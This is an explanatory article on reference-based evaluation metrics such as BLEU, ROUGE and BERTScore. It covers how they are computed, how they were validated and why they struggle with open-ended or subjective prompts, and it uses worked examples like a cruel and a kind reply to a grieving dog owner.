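# Reference-based metrics such as BLEU and BERTScore for open-ended tasks, and why researchers write reference answers by hand

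## What a reference answer is and why these metrics need one

Reference-based metrics score a text by its similarity to another text that people have already accepted as good. Researchers use them to test language models, the programs behind chatbots and machine translation. The best known, BLEU, came out of translation research at IBM in 2002. ROUGE followed in 2004 for summaries, and BERTScore, which compares meanings and not only exact words, appeared in 2019. These metrics appeal to researchers mostly because they run quickly and need little computing power. But they all need a good answer to compare with, and nobody has written one for many of the things people now ask chatbots.

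The prompt is the text that a person gives to the model, such as a question or a sentence to translate. The candidate is the model's response, which is the text being evaluated. The reference answer, or reference, is a text that people have accepted in advance as a good response to the same prompt. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) defines a reference as a text that can be considered correct, for instance because a human wrote or checked it. By this definition, a reference need not be the best answer or the only correct one.

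The metric is the formula that turns the comparison into a number. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, write down its general form. With $x$ for the reference and $\hat{x}$ for the candidate, a metric is a function

$$f(x, \hat{x}) \in \mathbb{R},$$

a rule that takes two texts and returns a number. Take $x$ away and there is nothing to compute, in the same way that one cannot subtract with a single number. The prompt, oddly enough, does not appear in the brackets at all. A program can calculate a BLEU or BERTScore value without ever having the question as input, so any information about what the person wanted has to come in through the reference.

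Most of these metrics build on two proportions. Precision is the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate. Suppose the reference is "Leaves change colour because chlorophyll breaks down" (seven words) and the candidate is "Chlorophyll breaks down in autumn" (five words). Three words match, so precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/7. Their harmonic mean, known as F1, is 0.5. The candidate "The green pigment decays" would get zero for both precision and recall, although it means much the same as the end of the reference. Embeddings can address this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model uses to represent a word or text, so that similar uses get similar numbers. A program can then measure how close "decays" is to "breaks down", even though they share no words.

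### The premise from translation

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues start from the idea that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. Their method therefore needs a numerical measure of closeness and a collection of good human translations. The measure counts runs of words that the machine and human translations share, and the collection held about 500 sentences from 40 news stories.

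For translation the premise is plausible, because the source text fixes the meaning. In one of the paper's examples, three people translate the same Chinese phrase as "a guide to action", "the guiding principle" and "the practical guide". The wording differs, but all three sentences are about an army that should obey the Party. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) classes both translation and summarization as directed generation, in which the output is a constrained transformation of the input.

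The same meaning can be worded in a great many ways. In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) had annotators type in equivalents, phrase by phrase, for 204 Arabic and Chinese sentences that averaged 24 words. Combining all the annotators' phrases gave a median of more than twenty billion English translations per sentence. Even these sets lacked some translations that people had produced independently. Turning an independent translation into its nearest match in the set took edits averaging 19% of the sentence's length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese.

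So a good translation need not be very close to the reference. The premise requires only that good translations be closer, on average, than bad ones. The scores in the BLEU paper fit this. In practice, a score of 1 means that a translation is identical to a reference. Translations by a native English speaker scored only about 0.26 against two references, but the best of three commercial systems scored 0.09.

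To find out whether BLEU scores tracked quality, Papineni and colleagues collected human ratings, meaning scores or preferences that people give to candidates. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated the output of the three systems and two human translators from 1 to 5. The correlation with BLEU was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 means that they have no such relation. Each of these correlations rests on only five points, and the large gap between the humans and the machines makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlations also concern averages over a whole test set, and Papineni and colleagues warn that scores for single sentences will often differ from human judgement.

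Researchers still usually test a metric by checking how well it agrees with human ratings. Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) write in *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* that using an automatic metric is sensible only if it correlates well enough with human preferences, and that this is rarely the case for generated text.

Outside translation, one has to spell out what the closeness premise takes for granted:

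- Good answers to the same prompt resemble each other, at least more than they resemble bad ones.
- The reference is itself a good answer.
- Distance from the reference means lower quality.

*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) surveys some twenty years of criticism and gives reasons to doubt the assumptions behind reference-based metrics. A handful of references cannot capture the range of acceptable outputs, and the comparison grows less reliable as tasks become more open-ended. References can also be faulty. In many datasets for describing tables in words, the human descriptions contain facts that are not in the table, so a model scores higher for adding similar unsupported facts. Similarity to human writing may also be a poor guide to usefulness. The survey cites a 2008 study by Belz and Gatt of systems that generate referring expressions, the phrases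 that let a reader pick out an object. The study concluded that how human-like these phrases are may have nothing to do with how well people perform the task with them. These problems appeared in tasks where the input determines much of the output, and there is little reason to expect the metrics to work better on tasks where it determines less.

### Open-ended and subjective

A prompt is open-ended if it has many good answers that need not resemble each other in wording or content. It is subjective if people disagree about which answers are good. A prompt can be one without the other. "Name a prime number above 100" has infinitely many good answers, but people don't disagree about which ones are good. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of deciding whether an online comment is offensive. Only two answers are available, but readers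 with different backgrounds give different ones, and there is no agreed truth to determine which is right.

For an open-ended prompt, researchers can in principle keep writing references until they cover more of the good answers. But this is slow. Dreyer and Marcu put the time for an adequate set at 4 to 7.5 hours per sentence, even with a source text that fixed the meaning. For a subjective prompt, extra references do not remove the difficulty, because people disagree about whether a given reference is good. Khurana and colleagues also distinguish ambiguity, where the text lacks information that a reader needs. Adding context can often resolve ambiguity, but differences in perspective remain even when everyone understands the words.

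Real prompts are often both open-ended and subjective. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort 37,426 short English prompts that people had sent to a chatbot, and counted 26,070 as open-ended and 8,817 as closed. The boundary is rough because a language model did the sorting. The researchers then took 50 of the open-ended prompts, with 15 answers to each, and had 25 people rate every answer. The raters often disagreed.

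### Three prompts

"Why do leaves change colour?" comes closest to translation, because the facts partly determine what an answer should contain, as a source text does for a translation. A decent answer will mention that chlorophyll breaks down and that yellow pigments then show through. Good answers therefore overlap in content, and partly in wording, because technical terms have few synonyms. People can also check a reference against a textbook, so it is fairly safe to assume that the reference is good.

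The weak point is choosing which good answer to use as the reference. If the question is why leaves change color, a sentence or two is right for a child, while a biology student may want the names of the pigments and the effect of shorter days. A long answer has low precision against a short reference, and a short answer has low recall against a long one, though neither is worse for differing from the reference. The prompt is also slightly ambiguous, since the person may be worried about a yellowing houseplant. An answer can also be close to the reference and still be wrong, as when "because chlorophyll builds up" differs by one word from the correct "because chlorophyll breaks up". Questions of this general kind are common, and requests to explain a concept made up 23.6% of the open-ended prompts in Jiang and colleagues' collection.

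A good reply to "My dog died yesterday and I can't stop crying" might offer sympathy, ask what the dog was like, or reassure the person that crying is normal, and these replies have little in common even in meaning. Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, call it a strong assumption that valid replies in a conversation share words. In their example, one friend suggests going to see a film. The reference reply turns the idea down in favour of something active, while the model's reply accepts and mentions a film about Turing. Both are sensible, but they share no words, so the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0. Their explanation is that a conversation so far restricts the next reply less than a source text restricts its translation.

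Distance from the reference is an even worse guide here. For example, the reference might be "I'm so sorry about your dog. It makes sense that you can't stop crying." The candidate "I'm so sorry about your dog, but it makes no sense that you can't stop crying" is cruel, even though it contains all 14 of the reference's words and adds only two. "What was she like? Losing a friend like that hurts" shares one word with the reference, and many people would find it kind.

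Experts can disagree about whether a reference is good. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues had three experts annotate supportive replies in 200 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. In one of the four rating schemes, agreement was 0.69 on how far the supporter gave unsolicited advice, but only 0.43 on how far the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing. In another scheme, agreement was 0.29 on whether a reply communicates an understanding of the other person's feelings. The experts mostly agreed on what a reply visibly contains but agreed much less on whether it conveys understanding, so a researcher who writes a single reference for the grieving dog owner has to choose one view of what a comforting reply is.

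The prompt "Write a short poem about a lighthouse" fixes a topic and a rough length and little else. One good poem may be about the keeper's loneliness and another may be a limerick about a gull. Zhang, Zecevic and colleagues (2025) point out in *ARGENT* that tasks like this usually have no references, because there is no input text for the output to reflect. Writing a reference does little to make the metrics' assumptions hold, since good poems need not resemble each other and readers with different tastes will not agree that the reference is good. A poem that differs more from the reference may even be better. Readers tend to value originality in a poem, yet a copy of the reference would get the top score, and stock phrases about crashing waves and guiding lights would raise the score of any candidate whose reference also used them. Creative tasks are common among open-ended prompts; Jiang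 and colleagues labelled 58% of theirs as creative (a prompt could have several labels).

Reference-based metrics assume that good answers resemble each other, and similarity among language models' creative answers does little to show that they do. Jiang and colleagues report that metaphors about time from 25 models fell mostly into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the two groups and argue that much of the measured similarity is simply what answers to the same prompt have in common. Whoever is right, a hundred near-identical model poems could all be very different from a good poem that a person wrote.

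Even so, researchers still use these metrics. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) surveyed conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was the most frequent automatic metric for both translation and dialogue. They attribute this partly to older datasets that come with a single reference. In summarization, *References Matter* (2025) found that 79% of recent papers used ROUGE and 44% used BERTScore.

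## Counting shared words: BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE measure the similarity of two texts by counting the words and phrases they share. The programs need no dictionary or grammar, so they work for any language whose text they can split into words. They count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. "Losing a dog" contains three unigrams (single words), two bigrams ("losing a" and "a dog") and one trigram.

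### BLEU step by step

BLEU starts from precision, which in its simple form can easily give a bad candidate a high score. Papineni and colleagues give the candidate "the the the the the the the", with the references "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the candidate occurs in a reference, so its precision is 7/7. BLEU therefore uses clipping, which caps the credit for a repeated word at the most times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in the first reference and once in the second, so only two of the seven words count and the precision falls to 2/7.

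The same rule applies to longer n-grams. In the example about the army that should obey the Party, the good translation matches its three references on 17 of 18 words and 10 of 17 bigrams. A bad translation, which begins "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook", matches on 8 of 14 words but only 1 of 13 bigrams. Bad translations often contain many of the right words in the wrong order, and counting longer n-grams helps detect this.

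For a whole test set, BLEU adds up the counts from all the candidates and divides only once:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}_{\text{clip}}(g)}{\sum_{C}\sum_{g \in C} \text{Count}(g)}$$

Here $C$ runs over the candidates and $g$ over the $n$-grams in each candidate. The formula sums the counts over all candidates before dividing, so a 40-word sentence has at least four times the weight of a 10-word sentence.

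This gives four precisions, $p_1$ to $p_4$. They shrink quickly as n grows, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect the single words. BLEU instead combines them with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, so that halving any one of them lowers the score by the same 16%. Papineni and colleagues stopped at 4-grams because this gave the best correlation with their English-speaking judges, although stopping at 3 or 5 worked about as well. Because the precisions are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole score zero, but Papineni and colleagues expected this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size.

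Precision also favours short candidates. The two-word candidate "of the" gets 2/2 for words and 1/1 for bigrams against the references about the army. BLEU counters this with a brevity penalty:

$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is the total length of the candidates and $r$ is the total length of the references. If a prompt has several references, $r$ includes the one closest in length to the candidate. Candidates with 80% of the references' length get a penalty of $e^{1-1.25}$, or about 0.78. Candidates that are too long get no penalty, because the extra words already lower their precision. The final formula is

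$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}.$$

Recall would be a more obvious guard against short candidates. Papineni and colleagues left it out because BLEU allows several references, which may use different words for the same thing. In their example, the references are "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do". The candidate "I always invariably perpetually do" recalls more of their words than "I always do" but is clearly worse. This argument does not apply when there is only one reference, as there usually is today, but the formula has not changed.

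### What the original validation tested

A single sentence can get an unfair score. If all the references have "economy of East Asia", a system that writes "East Asian economy" loses most of the longer matches. Papineni and colleagues expected these errors to cancel out over a test set, as long as the references came from several translators with different styles. By the same logic, the errors would not cancel out for a system whose style consistently differs from the references'.

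On the 500 sentences, the three commercial programs scored 0.05, 0.08 and 0.09. The human translator who was a native speaker of English scored 0.26, and the other, a native speaker of neither Chinese nor English, scored 0.19. The researchers then split the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and scored each block separately. Across all five systems, human and machine, the differences between each system and the next best were too consistent across the blocks to be due to chance, even for the two best programs.

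The two groups of ten judges rated a random subset of 50 sentences, each in all five translations. None of the judges was a professional translator. Both groups ranked the five systems in the same order as BLEU did. The native speakers of English rated only how readable and fluent the translations were, so the correlation of 0.99 for this group is with fluency, which doesn't guarantee that a translation is correct.

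The native speakers of Chinese could compare each translation with the original, and their ratings did not clearly separate the two human translators. The two translators' BLEU scores differed by 0.06, more than the gap between the best and worst of the three programs. So BLEU could separate bad translations from good ones, but there was already some reason to doubt it when both texts were good, as they usually are with current chatbots.

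### ROUGE, METEOR and chrF

Summaries pose a different problem from translations, because a summary can be accurate and still leave out the main point. In *ROUGE* (2004), Lin therefore divided the matches by the length of the reference, which gives recall:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{n-grams of the reference that also occur in the candidate}}{\text{all n-grams of the reference}}$$

ROUGE also clips matches. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts bigrams. In the earlier example about leaves, ROUGE-1 is the recall of 3/7, while BLEU uses the precision of 3/5. Recall alone favours long candidates. This mattered less for the summaries Lin studied, which had target lengths from about 10 to 400 words. Chatbot answers have no such target, and researchers now often report the F1 version of ROUGE, which includes precision.

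ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps. In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman", and the two candidates are "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". Each candidate shares one bigram with the reference ("the gunman"), so their ROUGE-2 scores are the same. The longest common subsequence is "police the gunman" for the first candidate and "the gunman" for the second, so their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.5. A third candidate, "the gunman police killed", contains both "the gunman" and "police killed", but ROUGE-L counts only one of them, so it also scores 0.5.

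Lin tested ROUGE on summaries from three years of a US government-sponsored evaluation. Judges had already scored each summary's content coverage by comparing it with one reference summary written by a person. Agreement with their scores can show that counting words is a fair substitute for a person who compares content, but not that resembling the reference makes a summary better, because the judges assumed this when they scored.

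It is also unclear which version of ROUGE to use. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric* (Oliva, Correia and colleagues, 2025) reviews later tests with conflicting results. In a study of news summaries, ROUGE-1 agreed least with human ratings and ROUGE-4 agreed most. ROUGE-1 did best on another dataset, and ROUGE-3 did best on summaries of scientific articles.

METEOR, which Banerjee and Lavie introduced in 2005, pairs up the words of the candidate and the reference one by one. It accepts different forms of a word ("good" and "goods") and synonyms ("good" and "well"), gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and lowers the score if the matching words are scattered. The metric chrF counts runs of characters instead of words, so "colour" and "colours" match in part, and it also combines precision and recall. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*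 (Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez, 2024) notes that metrics based on neural networks now agree better with human ratings of translations. But these newer metrics cover at most a few hundred of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, so BLEU and chrF are still useful for the rest.

### Two replies to a grieving dog owner

Counting shared words can score a cruel reply above a kind one. Suppose the prompt is "My dog died yesterday and I can't stop crying" and the reference is "I am so sorry for your loss. Losing a dog is losing a member of the family." One candidate is cruel: "I am not sorry for your loss. Losing a dog is not losing a member of the family." The other is kind: "That sounds heartbreaking. Grief like this takes time, so be gentle with yourself." The cruel reply shares nearly all its words with the reference, while the kind one shares only "so."

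In lower case and without punctuation, the reference has 17 words, the cruel reply 18 and the kind reply 13. In the table, each reply is a separate test set.

| | Cruel reply | Kind reply |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 16/18 | 1/13 |
| Bigrams | 13/17 | 0/12 |
| Trigrams | 10/16 | 0/11 |
| 4-grams | 8/15 | 0/10 |
| Brevity penalty | 1 | 0.74 |
| **BLEU** | **0.69** | **0** |
| ROUGE-L precision | 16/18 | 1/13 |
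| ROUGE-L recall | 16/17 | 1/17 |
| **ROUGE-L F1** | **0.91** | **0.07** |

For the cruel reply, the four precisions multiply to about 0.227, and the fourth root is 0.69. The only mismatches are the n-grams that contain one of the two "not"s. The kind reply shares only the word "so" with the reference, and that match is accidental because "so" means "very" in the reference and "therefore" in the reply.

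The word "not" reverses the meaning of both sentences in the cruel reply, but BLEU and ROUGE treat it like any other word that the reference lacks. A different missing word in the same place would lower the scores just as much. "I am very sorry for your loss. Losing a dog is like losing a member of the family" has "very" and "like" where the cruel reply has "not". This reply is kind, but its BLEU and ROUGE-L scores are exactly the same as the cruel reply's. METEOR does no better on the original pair. With exact matching only, its first version gives about 0.93 to the cruel reply and 0.03 to the original kind reply. Matching synonyms would hardly help, since the original kind reply offers a different sort of comfort from the reference, not the same comfort in other words.

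The cruel reply is contrived, and few chatbots would write it. The kind reply's zero is the more practical problem, because many sympathetic replies would share no 4-gram with this reference. BLEU would score them all zero, the same as a reply in the wrong language.

### Smoothing

The zeros come from the geometric mean. One missing 4-gram match is enough to wipe out all the shorter matches, which rarely happens over 500 sentences but happens all the time with a single answer. Smoothing is the usual remedy, and it replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. Chen and Cherry (2014), in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, compared seven ways of doing this. Three of them are easy to apply to the two replies:

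- Replacing each zero count with 0.1 gives the kind reply 0.01 and leaves the cruel one at 0.69.
- Replacing successive zeros with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 gives the kind reply 0.02, and the cruel one again stays at 0.69.
- Adding 1 to both the matches and the totals, for bigrams and longer, gives the kind reply 0.06 and the cruel one 0.71.

The kind reply's score varies about fivefold depending on the smoothing method, but it always stays far below the cruel reply's score. Smoothing can distinguish a reply that shares several bigrams with the reference from one that shares none. It adds no information about meaning, so it cannot help when the better reply overlaps less with the reference.

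Even in translation, smoothing improves BLEU only modestly. Chen and Cherry took pairs of translations where people had preferred one to the other, and checked how often BLEU gave the preferred one a higher score. For translations into English, Kendall's tau, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, rose from 0.165 without smoothing to 0.236 with the best method. This means that BLEU's ranking matched the human judges' in about 62% of the pairs instead of 58%.

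With smoothing, researchers can also score each answer separately and average the results, instead of pooling the counts as the original BLEU does. If a model writes the cruel reply to one grieving owner and the kind reply to another, with the same reference both times, pooling the counts gives a BLEU score of about 0.38, while the unsmoothed average is 0.34. Either score looks like the work of a mediocre model, and a reader could not tell from it that one reply was cruel and the other good.

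Cavalin and colleagues compared averaging with pooling on 492 sets of translations from 2023 and report that averages agree far more with human judgements. Part of their evidence looks doubtful, though. They drew 1,000 random samples from each test set, calculated pooled BLEU for each sample and took the mean. This mean estimates the ordinary pooled score, so the two should be very close, but their correlation was only 0.53. An error in calculating the pooled scores could explain this. Chen and Cherry found a much smaller advantage for averaging on translations into English. The correlation with human judgements of whole systems was about 0.76 for averages weighted by length and 0.72 for pooled scores.

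### Settings and software

The BLEU score for the same texts can vary with how a program splits them into units before counting, a step called tokenisation. The program may treat a full stop as a separate word, attach it to the word before or delete it. If the full stops in the condolence example count as words, the cruel reply's BLEU score rises from 0.69 to 0.73.

The differences are smaller for a whole test set, but they can still matter. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one system's output in twelve translation directions, processing the text in several common ways. Researchers usually multiply BLEU by 100, and on this scale the scores differed by about one point on average. The largest difference was for German into English, where one tokeniser gave 31.2 and the official one gave 33.0. Ignoring capital letters raised the official figure to 34.2. Post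 points out that many papers report improvements smaller than this.

Other settings include the maximum n-gram length, the smoothing method and the number of references. More references give a candidate more chances to match. Papers often omit these details. Post looked at seven influential papers, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It was unclear whether even that paper's scores ignored capital letters. The test data can vary too. One popular English–German test set has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not know this.

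Post's solution was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the references for standard test sets, splits all the text in the same way and prints a line listing the settings. *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the gold standard for published scores. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that many researchers still copied scores from earlier papers without knowing how the text had been split, and often left out SacreBLEU's line of settings. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2022) rescored several published models and found differences of up to 1.7 points. Researchers who write their own references for open-ended prompts have no official test set to download, so they need to publish the references along with the settings.

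ROUGE has similar problems. A program that computes it may treat "losing" and "lose" as the same word, or remove very common words before counting. Lin tried both options. The second can give the cruel reply in the condolence example a perfect score, because lists of common words often include "not" and "so", and without these two words the reply is identical to the reference.

*Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used ROUGE and found that most left out settings needed to reproduce the scores. Thousands of papers used unofficial versions of ROUGE with programming errors that produce incorrect scores. Because authors rarely name the software they used, readers usually cannot tell which published scores are affected.

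## Matching meanings with embeddings: BERTScore and related metrics

BERTScore uses embeddings to correct a weakness of BLEU, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with the reference "people like foreign cars". "Consumers prefer imported cars" means almost the same thing, while "people like visiting places abroad" is about travel. BLEU nevertheless gives the travel sentence the higher score, because it shares the bigram "people like" with the reference and the better candidate shares only the word "cars". (This takes smoothing, since plain BLEU would give both zero.)

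BLEU is also poor at detecting changes in word order over longer distances. If a candidate swaps cause and effect, with "B because A" instead of "A because B", the n-grams inside A and B stay the same and only the few around "because" change. The swap therefore lowers the score less when the clauses are longer.

### The algorithm

BERTScore takes its embeddings from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or from a similar model. BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of rarer words. The model then gives each token a contextual embedding, which depends on the text around it. The word "bank" therefore gets different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank loan", whereas older methods gave a word the same embedding everywhere.

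Next, the program compares every token $x_i$ of the reference with every token $\hat{x}_j$ of the candidate. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{x}_i \cdot \hat{\mathbf{x}}_j}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|\,\|\hat{\mathbf{x}}_j\|}$$

The program then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, which is called greedy matching. Recall is the average over the reference's $k$ tokens, and precision is the average over the candidate's $l$ tokens:

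$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i}\max_{j} s_{ij}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{j}\max_{i} s_{ij}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Here is an invented example, with two tokens in the reference and three in the candidate:

| | Candidate token 1 | Candidate token 2 | Candidate token 3 | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Reference token 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
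| **Best match** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | |

Recall is the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85. Precision is the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.80, and F1 is about 0.82. The second and third candidate tokens both match the second reference token. BLEU uses clipping to prevent this kind of double credit, but BERTScore has no equivalent. This seems to matter little in practice. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists repetition as a blind spot of several other metrics but not of BERTScore.

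The basic formula counts "the" as much as "chlorophyll". An optional weight, inverse document frequency (idf), gives rare words more influence. A token's weight is $-\log$ of the share of references in the test set that contain it. If half of the references contain the first token in the example and 1% contain the second, the second token weighs more than six times as much, and recall falls from 0.85 to 0.81, closer to the second token's 0.8. The weights are meaningful only with a large set of references. With a single hand-written reference, every token in it occurs in 100% of the references and gets a weight of zero.

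Another option is rescaling. In practice BERTScore values sit in a narrow band near the top of the range, which makes them hard to read. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired up random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and model, and took their average score as a baseline $b$. The rescaled score is

$$\frac{\text{score} - b}{1 - b}.$$

If $b$ is 0.80, the F1 of 0.82 in the example becomes about 0.12. Rescaling doesn't change which candidate scores higher, but readers would interpret 0.82 and 0.12 very differently, so a paper has to state whether it rescaled its scores.

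Researchers who report a BERTScore also have to name the model they used. Zhang and colleagues tried twelve and recommend a large version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, for English. These models process text in layers, and each layer produces its own embeddings. BERTScore was not trained on human ratings, but the researchers used human ratings of translations from 2016 to help choose the layer.

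### The original validation

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems, 351 for translation and 12 for image captioning. The main test used 149 translation systems from WMT18, the 2018 edition of a yearly translation competition.

When the researchers compared whole systems, BLEU left BERTScore little room for improvement. For translation into English from six of the seven languages, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was between 0.97 and 0.99, and BERTScore's was 0.99 or higher. For the seventh language, Turkish, which had only five systems, BLEU's correlation was 0.66 and BERTScore's was 0.50.

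A metric with such high correlations can still often fail to pick the best system. Zhang and colleagues also made artificial systems by mixing sentences from real ones, drew 100 of these at a time and checked whether a metric gave its top score to the one that people rated best. For Czech into English, BLEU did so in 13% of the draws and BERTScore in 18%. For German into English, the figures were 80% and 82%.

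The improvement is clearer for single sentences. Averaged over the seven languages, Kendall's tau for translation into English rose from 0.23 with BLEU to 0.37 with BERTScore. This means BERTScore agreed with people on about 68% of pairs of translations, compared with about 62% for BLEU. This is the paper's most encouraging result for researchers who want to score individual answers, but BERTScore is still only a rough guide to any one answer because it disagreed with people on nearly a third of pairs.

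Of the tasks used to validate BERTScore, image captioning is the closest to open-ended, since people can describe the same picture in many ways. Each picture had about five references, and BERTScore kept the best score among them. BERTScore recall had a correlation of 0.89 with the share of a system's captions that people judged at least as good as a human one. The correlation was only 0.32 for F1, −0.11 for precision, and about zero for BLEU. Precision may have done badly because a bland caption that mentions very little can score high on it. These figures are rough because only twelve systems were compared, but F1, which Zhang and colleagues recommend overall, did far worse than recall on this more open task. Someone who scores answers to new kinds of prompts can't know in advance which of the three BERTScore measures to trust.

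A last test used pairs of questions that share nearly all their words, as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" do. It measured how likely each metric was to score a true paraphrase higher than a false one, so guessing would get 0.5. BLEU got 0.53 and BERTScore got 0.69.

None of the 363 systems did open-ended tasks such as explaining, comforting or writing poems. In the translation tests, good candidates mostly differed from the reference in wording, and embeddings can match different wordings of the same meaning. The results therefore give no direct evidence of how well BERTScore works for equally good answers that differ in content. Oliva and colleagues make a similar point about metrics in general. Inventors validate them on different tasks with different data, so a good correlation in one setting doesn't show that a metric would do well in another.

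### MoverScore, sentence embeddings, BLEURT and COMET

MoverScore, also from 2019, uses contextual embeddings too but matches them differently. It treats the words of one text as piles of earth and calculates the least work needed to move them onto the words of the other. Each word has a limited weight, so several words can't all get full credit for matching the same word. If every token in the invented example has an equal share of its text's weight, the best arrangement gives an average similarity of about 0.77, compared with 0.82 for greedy matching. This stricter matching doesn't seem to help much. When Zhang and colleagues added MoverScore's other refinements to BERTScore, greedy matching did as well or better.

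A simpler method makes one embedding for each whole text and takes the cosine between the two. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) describes pooling the token embeddings into a single list of numbers, for example by averaging them. This is convenient, but the result no longer shows which words matched, and a program can't give some words more weight when it compares the texts.

Other metrics learn from human ratings. BLEURT feeds the candidate and the reference together into a BERT model, and a final layer turns the output into a score. Its developers trained it first on altered sentences from Wikipedia and then on ratings of translations. COMET also learns from translation ratings, but its input includes the source text, so unlike most of these metrics, it takes into account what the person asked for.

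Training a metric on human ratings, as was done with BLEURT, can help. In *Impact of Enriched Meaning Representations for Language Generation in Dialogue Tasks*, Vázquez and Torres (2026) compared BLEURT with the cosine of sentence embeddings on four dialogue datasets. BLEURT could detect omissions and other subtle errors that the cosine often missed. But in these datasets, a structured input listed what each sentence had to convey, so an omission was clearly an error. A reply to a grieving person may leave out something the reference mentions without being wrong.

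Trained metrics also rely on ratings from people who judged whether a translation conveyed the meaning, not whether a reply was comforting or a poem was any good. Zhang and colleagues warn that these metrics may work poorly on new kinds of text and that collecting ratings for each kind is expensive. COMET also requires a source text. For a chatbot, the prompt would have to take its place, but a good answer is not a translation of the prompt.

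### Small changes that matter

With BERTScore, as with BLEU, one wrong word can make a translation wrong while most of the other words still match the reference. Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, tested both metrics on errors like this, using German sentences that had two good English translations and one or two bad ones. They used one good translation as the reference and checked whether the other scored higher than the bad ones. It did 75.5% of the time with BERTScore and 36.2% with BLEU. BERTScore did best when the error was an obviously wrong content word, and worst on punctuation and small grammatical words. For example, when the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", "You're crazy, right?" should score higher than "You're crazy, or?"

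In a second test, the reference was sometimes a corrected version of the bad translation. In those cases, BERTScore's accuracy fell from at least 97% for every type of error to 50% or less for all but one. The bad translation shared most of its wording with the corrected version, while the good one had been written independently. Making references by polishing one model's answers would give that model's uncorrected answers the same advantage.

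For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took good machine translations into English and put exactly one error into each copy, using 35 types of change. One copy replaces the presenter Stephen Colbert with John Oliver, and another says that a committee "didn't recommend" a resignation it had recommended. BERTScore scored the undamaged version higher 98% of the time, compared with 79% for BLEU, so on this test the problem looks minor.

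But the drops in score were often tiny. Karpinska and colleagues divided each drop by the drop for an essentially empty translation. For BERTScore, a wrong number produced a relative drop of 0.044, while putting the whole sentence in lower case produced one of 0.33, more than seven times as large. BERTScore can usually rank two texts correctly when they differ only in the error, but real answers differ in many ways at once, and the penalty for a false statement can easily be smaller than the penalty for unusual but correct wording.

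The trained metrics have the same weakness. In one example from *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023), a recent version of BLEURT gives 0.67 to a sentence that negates the reference. The researchers retrained a small BLEURT model and a sentence-embedding model on tens of thousands of pairs, half of them paraphrases and half negations. The table shows how much different errors lower the score on the scale from *DEMETR*, where 1 is the drop for an empty translation.

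| Error | BLEURT | Retrained BLEURT | Sentence cosine | Retrained cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated translation | 0.81 | 1.64 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Negation | 0.15 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Wrong name | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
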